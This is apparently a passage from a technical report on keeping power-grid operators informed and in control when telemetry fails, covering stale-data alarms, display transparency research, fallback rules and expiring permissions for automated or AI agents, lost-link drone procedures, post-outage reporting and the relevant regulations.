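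All these checks rely on one company's staff noticing and handling an alarm. The European operators therefore added one that works from outside, using the clock error that builds up when frequency is off. The two coordination centres, Amprion and Swissgrid, raise an alarm when

|D(t) − D(t − 4 h)| > 6 s

where D is the difference between grid time and true time. Losing 6 seconds in four hours corresponds to an average deviation of about 21 mHz. Swissgrid compares two readings of the grid clock and Amprion adds up the frequency deviation, so that a fault in one method does not silence both. If the centres agree that the deviation is real, they set a shared warning light to yellow and work through a checklist. If they can't find the source, they telephone and email every operator on the continent and ask each to check its own controller.

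At ENTSO-E's rounded figure of 30,000 MW/Hz for the continent, a 20 mHz deviation means an error of about 600 MW. Smaller errors will usually go unnoticed unless a local check catches them. Even in January 2019, the grid clock lost an average of only about 5.6 seconds every four hours up to the morning when Amprion noticed the problem. Because the error was growing, the alarm would probably have sounded before Amprion noticed, but perhaps not many hours before.

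### Marking numbers that depend on old data

Once software has detected a stale reading, it can mark every result that depends on that reading. Giving each result the worst quality flag among its inputs works for a sum of three flows, but not for a state estimator. An estimator has thousands of inputs, and on most days at least one will be bad, so the warning would almost always be on and operators would learn to ignore it.

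A display is more useful if it shows how much old data could affect a reading. Suppose area control error (ACE) reads −40 MW, but one of the border flows used to calculate it is 12 minutes old. If past records show that this flow can change by 90 MW in 12 minutes, the true ACE could be anywhere from −130 to +50 MW, and the operator doesn't know whether the area has too little power or too much. If the flow rarely changes by more than 5 MW in that time, the range is −45 to −35 MW, and a small mark beside the number is enough.

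The calculation is harder when several readings are old. If four flows could each have changed by up to 90 MW, the worst-case error in their total is ±360 MW. Treating the changes as independent narrows the range to ±180 MW, because changes in different directions partly cancel. But flows tend to change together when the wind drops across a region, so the ±180 MW range would be too narrow when the operator most needs it to be right.

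An operator also needs to see the numbers that a controller is using. In 2019, TenneT's staff read out the correct flows from SCADA over the telephone while AGC was using different values. A display can show AGC's input for each border line beside the best alternative measurement, with the source and age of each. European operators already check manually each day that the values are plausible and that the controller is using the correct input channel. A permanent display would let them spot errors between those checks. Some companies' software can also mark a reading as suspect and exclude it from the controller when it disagrees with the estimator.

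The North American standard applies the same idea to analysis programs. Companies must show operators the quality of the results used to assess the grid. One measure of quality is how far a solution differs from live measurements. For example, "Solved at 14:10, two substations on old data" is a better label than "solved".

Marking data on the display matters even more when staff have to reconstruct the state of the grid by hand. EPRI's *Situational Awareness During Extreme Loss of Control Center Capabilities*, a 2019 project notice from an American research institute, describes a method for outages in which all normal communications fail. Staff go to selected substations as "human remote terminal units" and report readings over emergency channels. Software uses those readings to estimate demand at the other substations, updates the last power-flow model from before the outage, and tests what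 would happen if another line failed. An operator looking at the result needs to know which demand figures are based on technicians' readings, how old those readings are, and which figures are estimates.

### Showing what unseen automation is probably doing

Researchers use "transparency" to mean how fully an interface shows what an automated agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. (The agent can be a fixed-rule controller or an AI model.) *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) uses the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example of what can happen without transparency. Faulty sensors gave an automatic system the wrong angle for the aircraft, and the system kept pushing the nose down. The pilots could not see that it was active, and their manual did not mention it.

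But some automation can safely stay out of sight. Skraaning and colleagues point to electronic stability control in cars, which corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year. Likewise, when a substation's telemetry fails, the control room display needs a line only for each device whose unseen action could change what the operator should do next.

Chen and colleagues proposed the best-known design model in 2014, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. At the first level, the interface shows an automated agent's current state, goals and plans. The second level adds the agent's reasoning, and the third adds its predictions and their uncertainty. The model assumes that the agent's current state is available to the interface. After a telemetry failure, the state shown is partly a prediction, so the display has to separate confirmed information from what software has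 inferred.

The table below is an invented example of a display. It shows a substation called Northfield at 14:12, after its data stopped at 14:00.

| Equipment | Last confirmed | Now | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border line to Easton | 180 MW, breaker closed | 174 MW, breaker closed | Flow measured at Easton 4 seconds ago; breaker inferred from the flow |
| Line to Weston | 95 MW, breaker closed | Unknown | No live meter at Weston |
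| Voltage regulator | Automatic, position +10 of ±16, last moved 13:57 | Probably about +13; could be −14 to +16 | Estimated from a 2% fall in voltage at Easton |
| Relays on the Easton line | Comparing both ends | Slower protection from local readings | Fallback rule; Easton's relay reports the link lost |
| Power plant | On AGC, 240 MW, last signal received 13:59 | Holding about 240 MW | Fallback rule only; nobody has called the plant |
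| AGC's input for the Easton line | Northfield meter | Easton meter | Confirmed in the control centre; changed at 14:01 |

The display's line for the regulator gives a probable position and a range of possible ones. Each step raises voltage by about 0.6%, so the regulator has probably taken about three steps to offset the 2% fall. If it waits half a minute before each step, it could have taken up to 24 in 12 minutes, and a minute from now the range will cover every position. The display should then show only the probable position, or "unknown" if Easton's voltage is also missing.

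The power plant's line is the weakest because it is based only on a rule. If the plant's equipment has the wrong settings, its output may be far from 240 MW. When the display shows that basis, the operator can see whom to call to confirm the output. For a language-model agent that makes its own plans, there may be no rule to apply, so the display may have only the last confirmed command and a copy of the plan.

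The "Now" column should show 174 MW and 240 MW in different colours or type, because an operator in a hurry would otherwise read both as measurements.

### Does transparency improve performance?

The experiments on Chen's model mostly support showing more. In one, participants watched a simulated infantry patrol accompanied by a robot that carried supplies. They understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next state better when the display included predictions. The effects were modest, with the type of display accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores (η² ≈ 0.06). Adding the robot's uncertainty to the display did not improve scores further.

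In another experiment, Mercado and colleagues had college students choose between an agent's plans for military vehicles. The students were best at accepting correct advice and rejecting mistakes when they could see the agent's reasoning and predictions. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface. Students again did best with the fullest display, which this time included uncertainty, but they took longer to decide.

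Skraaning and colleagues do not find this evidence convincing. They note that researchers, sometimes within one laboratory, put different information at the same level of the model, so the experiments do not all test the same thing. They also found inconsistent results for performance and weak effects on situation awareness.

Wider reviews disagree too. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments in 2022 and found a generally positive trend for transparency. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) adds that several of those studies found no gain in accuracy from more transparency, though none found a significant loss. Short also reports the average effects from a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues. If these are standardised differences, as is usual, an effect of 1 means a change of one standard deviation.

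| Measure | Routine work | After the automation failed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | −1.02 | −0.44 | −0.99 |
| Trust in the automation | +0.72 | +1.12 | +0.81 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.22 | +0.92 | +0.45 |

After a failure, transparency reduced errors less than half as much as it did in routine work, but it increased trust and dependence more. Some of that dependence may be sensible, because people who understand an automated system can keep using the parts that work. But if the display shows a predicted state based on old data, greater dependence could do harm.

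*How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) reaches a more sceptical conclusion than Sargent and colleagues, who combined 81 studies. Rajabiyazdi sorted 46 experiments by the kind and amount of information they added, to compare similar ones. *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, also by Rajabiyazdi, reports that one such comparison, of ten studies, did not support the conclusion that transparency improves performance on average. Ten varied studies can easily miss a real benefit, so this result weakens the case for a general rule but doesn't show that transparency is ineffective. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or whether researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished.

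The most relevant evidence comes from experienced operators. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. In two experiments, crews performed better when displays showed the activity of local automation such as controllers, interlocks and protection systems. The benefit did not appear in a third experiment, in which automation took over whole procedures and had its own agent displays. In van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, 34 ship navigators supervised an automatic collision-avoidance system. Transparency affected their situation awareness and performance but not their workload.

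Voltage regulators and relays resemble the local automation in the first two nuclear experiments, so those experiments offer reasonable support for showing operators what these devices are doing. An agent that carries out its own plan is closer to the automation in the third, so a grid company should test its display with operators before assuming that it helps.

### When the agent's own data are wrong

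None of these accounts describes a test in which the display lost contact with the agent. A few experiments gave the agent faulty or uncertain information, and these come closest to a telemetry failure.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment in which 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A software adviser recommended the wrong vehicle in a quarter of the missions because it had left out a relevant condition, such as rain on the route, or miscalculated its effect. In half the missions, the display showed which conditions the adviser had included in its calculation. A student who compared these with the map could see, for instance, that the rain was missing.

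The fuller display made students much better at accepting correct advice (partial η² = 0.34, where researchers usually call 0.14 large), but no better at rejecting wrong advice. They also became more inclined to agree with the adviser in general. Many apparently took the extra detail as a reason to trust the advice instead of using it to look for mistakes.

Half the students also saw how confident the adviser was. "Highly confident" advice was right about 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" advice about 60%. Students rejected more of the wrong advice when confidence was lower, but they also rejected more of the correct advice, so the labels brought no overall benefit. A 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter had a better result with pilots who received advice about ice on the aircraft. In that study, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was usually a good decision.

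If designers use the same grey to mark a reading that is 20 seconds late and one that is 12 minutes old, the colour separates good data from bad about as poorly as the students' labels did. Operators may ignore the mark or discard readings that are still useful. A mark that appears only when the value could have changed enough to affect a decision should work better, though nobody seems to have tested this in a control room.

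In a study by Helldin and colleagues, information about the accuracy and uncertainty of sensors helped people classify targets correctly, but it also slowed their decisions and increased their workload. In Short's second experiment, people received snowfall forecasts that contained calculation errors, sometimes with the raw data that would reveal them. Across both of Short's experiments, raw data tended to help most when the forecasts were less reliable.

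In the vehicle and snowfall experiments, the correct information was still on the screen. A telemetry failure removes it or leaves a frozen reading that matches the agent's explanation. If an agent explains that it raised a plant's output because a line carried 180 MW, it will seem right to an operator who sees the same frozen 180 MW on the diagram. The explanation is useful only if the display also shows when the reading was taken, or if another source contradicts the reading.

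### Alarm floods and crowded screens

Every check and label in this section takes up display space and operators' attention. Marot and colleagues report that upgrades to protection and control equipment have typically brought far more alarms and data into control rooms, and that superfluous information now overwhelms operators. Skraaning and colleagues warn that showing the workings of too many systems can also overload people, and cite a 2009 simulator experiment in which such information distracted operators from their main tasks.

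When a whole substation stops reporting, alarms for its missing points can fill the alarm list and hide a line trip elsewhere. A single alarm, such as "Northfield, no data since 14:00, 400 points affected", gives the operator nearly all the useful information. The operator can open the full list of affected points if necessary.

Some alarms must stay out of the group. Suppose Easton reports at 14:05 that its end of the line has tripped. A simple program would attribute this alarm to the lost telemetry, because it involves Northfield and arrives during the outage. But the alarm comes from working equipment and is the most important one of the hour. A sensible rule would group only the alarms that the lost data create, and show anything measured elsewhere separately.

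Graded alarms might reduce the harm done by false alarms. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites studies in which people did better with alarms that distinguished a possible problem from a likely one than with alarms that were only on or off. The participants were doing a second task at the same time, as control-room operators usually are. For a frozen reading, the display could show an unobtrusive mark after a minute without change, and make a sound only when a second source conflicted with it.

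### Displays organised around tasks

Marot and colleagues, who include staff of the French and Dutch grid companies, want a more thorough change. They argue that control rooms have added tools piece by piece and that operators now need a single interface, called "hypervision", built around their decisions. Software would take over routine jobs such as logging and reporting, and operators would spend more time planning ahead. The proposal is a vision for future control rooms and still needs testing with operators.

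For the silent substation, such a display might replace the alarms with the single task of finding out whether Northfield's regulator can support the evening peak. The task would have a deadline, say 17:00, when demand is due to rise. The display would show the regulator's estimated position of +13, mark it as unconfirmed, and name the technician who could confirm it. Checking the power plant's output might be a separate task, assigned to a colleague so that the two operators don't call the same people.

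This arrangement suits a telemetry outage well in one respect, because an operator who has lost data needs to keep track of what nobody knows yet. A conventional alarm list records events, so an unanswered question produces no alarm and is easy to forget over a long outage or a change of shift.

In *The future role of human operators in highly automated electric power systems*, Prostejovsky, Brosinsky and colleagues (2019) also start from operators' tasks when they propose a design for decision support. They expect people to remain essential in extreme grid conditions. Any such display would therefore have to help operators in the conditions where its model of their work is most likely to be wrong.

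A task-centred display selects what matters before the operator sees it, using the same incomplete data. If the software treats the line to Weston as lightly loaded because its last good value was 95 MW, it may never create a task to check that line. The operator therefore still needs easy access to the plain diagram of the grid, with the age of every reading on it and blanks where the value is unknown.

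## What should automation be allowed to do unobserved, and how should it report afterwards?

Engineers have to decide in advance what a power plant's controller will do if operators stop receiving data on the plant's output. They can let the controller continue as normal, let it continue within narrower limits, make it hold its last output, or make it move to a preset state. Their choice affects how well operators can predict the plant's output and how much harm follows if the grid changes while the data are missing.

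### Four fallback rules compared

Suppose a plant is producing 300 MW when it loses its telemetry and its link to the control room. It can run between 100 and 500 MW and change its output by 20 MW every five minutes. Over the next hour, demand rises by 150 MW and no other plant responds.

| Fallback rule | Output after an hour | Resulting shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 100 to 500 MW | None if the controller's data are good, up to 350 MW if they are bad |
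| Continue within 30 MW of the last output | 270 to 330 MW | 120 to 180 MW |
| Hold the last output | 300 MW | 150 MW |
| Move to a preset 200 MW | 200 MW | 250 MW |

A controller that continues can do the most good and the most harm, and after an hour the operator knows almost nothing about its output. Narrower limits reduce the harm from bad data, but they stop a controller with good data from meeting most of the new demand. Holding is easy to predict but leaves someone else to correct the whole shortage. The preset state is just as predictable, but here it makes the shortage worse. If demand had fallen by 150 MW instead, the preset would have left a surplus of 50 MW, compared with 150 MW for holding.

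Voltage regulators and governors can usually keep running, because they measure what they need on site. A controller that depends on distant readings can run within narrower limits as a reasonable compromise during a short telemetry outage. Equipment can switch to a preset state if that state is safe whatever the rest of the grid is doing. For instance, when feeder switches disable automatic restoration, some customers wait longer for power, but the switches won't restore power to a line that a crew is repairing.

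Limits on single plants don't keep the total change small. Ten plants that are each allowed to change output by 30 MW can together change it by 300 MW, and they may well all move in the same direction if they respond to the same bad reading. If a language-model agent issues the commands, a simple program at the plant can enforce the limit by rejecting any command outside 270 to 330 MW. If the limit exists only in the agent's written instructions, the operator has to trust that the agent followed them.

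### Stopping can be as dangerous as acting

In Germany in January 2019, AGC followed frozen readings and left its area up to 1,000 MW short. The case shows the danger of acting on bad data, but it does not establish that automation should stop whenever its data stop.

Operators may have to act at once even when no equipment has moved. If the remedial action scheme on the lines between Oregon and California loses its communications and stops working, a flow that was safe a minute earlier may be too high. Guttromson and colleagues conclude that a widespread loss of communications in North America would require operators to cut power transfers immediately by changing plants' output or disconnecting customers.

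One of their recommendations avoids some of this dilemma. While communications work, grid operators would regularly calculate emergency dispatch schedules and send them to plants to use if the links fail. A plant's schedule might be 300 MW at 16:00, 380 MW at 17:00 and 450 MW at 18:00. The control room would have the same schedule, so the plant's output would be about as predictable as under a hold, but it would also follow the expected rise in demand. Unlike frequency, a schedule also specifies each plant's share of the power.

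While the market is suspended, AEMO may fall back on a recent advance schedule. It does not treat the schedule as current if demand has moved too far from the forecast, or if a plant's availability or a transmission limit has changed materially. Operators without telemetry can judge the overall balance of supply and demand from frequency, but they have to telephone to check plant availability and transmission limits.

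### Permissions that expire

A rule that is sensible for ten minutes can be dangerous after three hours, so engineers can give an agent permission to act only for a fixed time. The control room keeps renewing the permission while the link works. If the renewals stop, a timer at the plant ends the permission and the controller switches to a hold or a schedule. The timer has to be at the plant because the control room can't withdraw a permission over a broken link.

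The faster a plant's output can change, the shorter automation's permission to act unobserved should be. If operators can tolerate an error of 60 MW and output can change by 4 MW a minute, the longest safe period is 15 minutes.

The operator also has to allow for a lost renewal. Suppose the control room renews the permission every five minutes, each renewal lasts 15 minutes, and the link fails at about 14:10. The permission ends at 14:25 if the 14:10 renewal arrived, and at 14:20 if it didn't. Between 14:20 and 14:25, the operator can't tell which mode the plant is in. After that, the operator can be sure the permission has expired, as long as the timer worked.

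Under AEMO's 2023 procedure, the dispatch engine stops using old unscheduled readings after 72 hours and switches to default values, but only if *all* SCADA data are suspect. If only single readings are suspect, the engine can normally keep using their last good values indefinitely, along with previous targets in place of plants' missing outputs. The limit therefore doesn't cover the more common failure, in which a few points fail and nobody repairs them.

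Time limits can also be combined with other conditions. AEMO may suspend the market after a large SCADA failure once the failure has lasted 30 minutes and staff don't expect a repair within another ten. It may act sooner if, for example, the flow between Queensland and New South Wales differs from the engine's target by more than 200 MW for three five-minute intervals in a row. This rule suspends the market rather than the automation, but an automated agent's permission could end in the same way, after a set time or as soon as a local measurement leaves a set range.

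If many permissions expire at the same time, they can cause a disturbance. If 200 batteries are each supplying 2 MW and all return to zero when the same timer runs out, the grid loses 400 MW at once. Spreading the expiry times over ten minutes reduces this to about 40 MW a minute, which other plants can more easily replace.

### Aircraft that lose their link

Remotely piloted aircraft have a similar problem. The pilot sends commands and receives the aircraft's data over a radio link. If the link fails, the aircraft flies a route that its crew programmed in advance. Many transponders also switch to code 7400, which shows air traffic controllers that the aircraft has lost its link. According to CFI Notebook, a pilot-training site, the lost-link plan should include at least a route, altitudes, places to circle, communication procedures, and points at which to end the flight if nobody can recover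 the aircraft.

The procedures differ between aircraft and missions, so researchers at NASA and San Jose State University compared several. *UAS Contingency Management*, by Fern, Rorie and Shively, describes a simulation of busy Southern California airspace with 12 retired controllers who had all worked there. Each controller handled ten 17-minute runs of heavy traffic that included one remotely piloted aircraft. In some runs nothing went wrong. In others the aircraft lost its link and turned back after one minute, turned back after eight minutes, or kept its course and changed altitude by about 1,000 feet. In the rest, an engine problem made it descend at once for an emergency landing.

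The procedure made no statistically significant difference to workload, how quickly traffic moved, or how often aircraft came too close to one another. But the controllers ranked keeping the course best, followed by the late turn, the early turn and the emergency landing, so they preferred small changes and time to prepare.

The lack of a measurable difference is weak evidence that the procedure doesn't matter. Fern and colleagues point out that the controllers were unusually skilled, that the study tested only one traffic pattern, and that most of the procedures were already designed to limit disruption. The study also had no runs without a remotely piloted aircraft, so the aircraft's presence alone may have raised the workload in every condition.

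*Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020) later tested ways of telling air traffic controllers which route an unmanned aircraft will follow after it loses its link. Ten active controllers who handle high-altitude traffic between airports took part. They received the route one or four minutes after the aircraft lost its link, and the aircraft turned onto that route two or four minutes later. The remote pilot read the route out by radio, a researcher handed over a printed copy, or the route appeared in the controller's software, ready to accept.

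| How the route arrived | Average time to finish entering it | Workload from the lost link (1–10) | Effectiveness of the method (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read out by the pilot | 228 seconds | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Printed copy | 110 seconds | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| In the software | 63 seconds | 3.5 | 8.8 |

When the aircraft turned after two minutes, controllers had often not finished entering a route the pilot had read out. Nearly all entries were complete within seven minutes. Thompson and colleagues recommend giving controllers the route within two minutes and allowing at least four more before the aircraft turns. With the software, one controller never noticed the small marker showing that a new route was available.

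In a companion study near airports, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, built lost-link routes into published flight procedures, and controllers rated them effective. Controllers can know these routes beforehand, so they have less to learn during a failure.

These results suggest that grid operators should have each plant's fallback plan on screen before the link fails, and that the plant should wait a few minutes before making any large change. An operator who has to ask for the plan by telephone is like the air traffic controller who has to write down a route as the pilot reads it out.

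### Where the comparison breaks down

When a drone loses its link to the pilot, air traffic controllers can still see it on radar, so they can check that it is following its plan and respond if it isn't. Fern and colleagues mention a US Navy drone that did not follow its lost-link procedure as expected and flew into restricted airspace around Washington in 2010. A grid operator who has lost a plant's telemetry has only the plan, and may not notice a departure from it until the effects show up on a working meter.

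Air traffic controllers can also move other aircraft out of the way. Grid operators have no equivalent for a power plant, because power spreads over every available path and a change at one plant alters the flow on many lines at once.

In both studies, only one aircraft at a time lost its link. On a grid, a single telecommunications failure can affect hundreds of devices, and plans that are safe individually may not be safe in combination. Grid companies would have to test the plans together, for example by simulating what happens if every plant in a region follows its schedule while demand is 5% above the forecast.

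### When the data come back

Suppose Northfield, the silent substation, reconnects at 15:10 after a 70-minute telemetry outage. Its RTU has stored the events that occurred during the outage. With the DNP3 protocol, SCADA normally requests these events first and then all the current values, so that an old event doesn't overwrite a newer value.

The RTU sends its most urgent class of events first, so the messages don't arrive in the order in which things happened.

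| Arrives | Message | When it happened | What it means at 15:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:10:02 | Breaker on the Weston line opened | 14:31 | Out of date |
| 15:10:02 | Breaker on the Weston line closed | 14:33 | Still closed |
| 15:10:03 | Transformer too hot | 15:09 | Needs attention now |
| 15:10:05 | Voltage regulator moved to +11 | 14:02 | Out of date; it is now at +15 |

An ordinary alarm list would sound an alarm for the breaker even though the breaker closed again 37 minutes ago, which could distract the operator from the transformer. Sorting the list by arrival time would put the regulator's first move last. A better display would keep the replayed events in a separate list, in the order they happened, and sound alarms only for conditions that still exist.

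The time stamps may also be wrong. If the RTU loses its time signal along with its link, its clock drifts. A drift of 20 parts per million adds up to about 0.6 seconds over eight hours, while relays and breakers act in about a tenth of a second. Suppose the breaker at Northfield opened 0.1 seconds before the one at Easton, but Northfield's clock was 0.6 seconds fast. Easton's opening would appear first in the combined log, and an engineer might look for the fault at the wrong end of the line.

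Some events may never arrive, because an RTU can store only a limited number and has to discard some once its memory is full. DNP3 has a flag that reports this. If the operator's display doesn't show the flag, a gap in the log looks the same as a period when nothing happened.

Automation can also misread the replay. An agent that responds to alarms might act at 15:10 on a breaker opening from 14:31 unless it checks when the event happened. Commands from the control centre can be out of date too. If a program there held a 14:01 order to raise a plant's output by 50 MW and sent it as soon as the link returned at 15:10, the plant would be following a decision made 69 minutes earlier. Commands, like permissions, therefore need an expiry time.

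Someone also has to remove the temporary values. At AEMO, a value that staff enter by hand overrides even good telemetry, so it can stay in use after the real measurement returns.

### What the agent should report

The stored events show what the equipment did, but operators also need a record from the automated agent to understand why. The table gives an invented example for an agent that controlled a power plant during the outage.

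| Part of the report | Example | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Lowered output from 240 to 220 MW | The plant's meter |
| Times | Decided at 14:08:05, sent the command at 14:08:07, plant at 220 MW by 14:13 | The plant's own records |
| Data it relied on | 180 MW on the Easton line, measured at 13:59:58 | Easton's records, which show 150 MW at 14:08 |
| Current mode | Following the emergency schedule since 14:15, when its permission ended | The controller's status signal |
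| Unfinished work | A second reduction, to 200 MW, not sent | The command log |

The data entry explains the most, because it shows that the agent lowered the plant's output in response to a reading that was eight minutes old and 30 MW too high. The report has to give the value the agent used at the time. If the report instead took the 14:08 flow from a database that staff had since corrected, the entry would show 150 MW and the agent's decision would make no sense.

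The unfinished work matters most to the operator who takes over. If the agent planned two reductions and made only one, it might make the second as soon as it reconnects, so the operator has to cancel or approve the second one before then.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners from six other countries, supports several of these entries. Its example of an audit trail includes the times, inputs and outputs of an AI system, and it advises companies to log the AI under a separate identity from people and other machines. On the grid, separate identities would show whether an operator, AGC or an AI agent had sent a command to a plant that all three could control.

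For a language-model agent, ordinary software, and not the model, should write these entries as events happen.

### Checking before automatic control resumes

Suppose the report lists the plant at 220 MW but the meter reads 240 MW. The command may have been lost, or the plant may have changed its output later. If automatic control resumed from the reported figure, its first calculation would be wrong by 20 MW. With several plants, the errors could add up to a disturbance just as the operators expected normal operation to resume.

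The measurements need to be checked separately, because the first values after a reconnection may be old. Staff can wait until the readings change, compare the two ends of each line, and see whether the state estimator agrees. They can then run the controller with its output blocked to see what it would do. If AGC would immediately raise a plant by 100 MW while frequency is normal, the controller may still be holding an error from before the outage. Reconnecting a few plants at a time limits the damage from a mistake that these checks miss. But it also leaves some plants under automatic control and others not for a time, as AEMO found in January 2021.

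Even after data returns, AEMO resumes a suspended market only once staff have removed the cause or kept it from affecting the market, and judge that the same cause is very unlikely to force another suspension within 24 hours. After a failure of its own systems, AEMO also gives at least 30 minutes' notice before resuming. An agent that acts every few seconds might not need to wait as long, but a link that has just come back may well fail again, and each failure and return would trigger another change of mode.

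### Training with missing and frozen data

Blanking every screen in a simulator is easy and gives operators practice in telephoning plants and working from frequency, but it doesn't teach them to notice a failure. To teach that, an instructor could freeze one border reading while everything else runs, or make the alarm program fail silently, as it did in Ohio in 2003. The exercise should continue until the data return, so that operators also practise sorting old alarms from new ones and checking an agent's report.

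The instructor can measure how many minutes pass before someone doubts the reading, which source they check it against, and whether they correctly say what AGC has done in the meantime. Some runs should have no fault, because operators would otherwise learn to expect one in every exercise, as they wouldn't on a real night shift.

The best evidence that experiencing automation failures in training helps operators comes from outside the grid. In a 2008 laboratory study, *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. People who had experienced software failures during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that failures could happen. Even so, the training was not enough to stop people from following wrong advice. Nobody seems to have published a comparable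 measurement for grid operators and frozen telemetry, so it is unknown how much this training would help in a control room.

NERC requires companies responsible for the most critical transmission limits to train their operators for emergencies with a simulator or similar technology, but lets the companies choose the scenarios. CISA warns that people who rely too heavily on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it, which is a good reason to include scenarios in which operators have to switch the agent off.

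### What the rules require

In North America, the duties are spread over several NERC standards.

| Standard | Main duties that apply when data fail |
|---|---|
| TOP-010-1(i) | Set criteria for data quality, show the quality to operators, and monitor the alarm program |
| BAL-005-1 | Flag missing or invalid data in ACE, and notify the reliability coordinator within 45 minutes if ACE has been unavailable for more than 30 |
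| TOP-001 | Assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, and test backup data equipment in the main control centre every 90 days |
| EOP-004 | Report a complete loss of monitoring or control that lasts 30 minutes or more |
| EOP-008 | Have backup control working within two hours of losing the main control centre, manage the risks in between, and test the plan every year |

The two hours allowed by the backup standard are longer than the average EMS outage of 73 minutes, so a company can comply and still have operators work through a whole outage without full monitoring. None of these standards specifies what an automated agent should do when it loses its data, how long it may continue, or what it must report when the link returns.

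CISA's voluntary guidance addresses these questions more directly. It advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also says companies should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and include ways to bypass or replace a failed AI system in their emergency procedures. This is sound advice for an AI model that starts to give bad answers, but it is harder to apply when telemetry fails, because the non-AI system may depend on the same missing readings and the person approving an action can't see its result. CISA recognises that each sector has its own safe states, so grid companies have to decide when holding a plant's output is safer than letting it follow a schedule.

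In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI. People who supervise such a system must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. Annex III lists AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply in August 2026, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that they now apply from 2 December 2027. In general, systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

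The delay came with a narrower definition of a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimising performance, automation or assisting users, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. A program that only looks for cheaper ways to run the grid might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, while an agent whose mistakes could black out a city would probably fall under them. Many grid tools lie between these cases, and a tool that only advises operators on an ordinary day may matter far more during a telemetry outage, when they have little else to check it against.

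The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. It doesn't require anyone to compare the log with measurements before the system resumes control, and Article 14 doesn't specify how a person should stop an agent they can no longer reach. A stop button in the control room uses the same kind of link as the telemetry, so if that link has failed, only a timer at the plant or a person on site can stop the agent.
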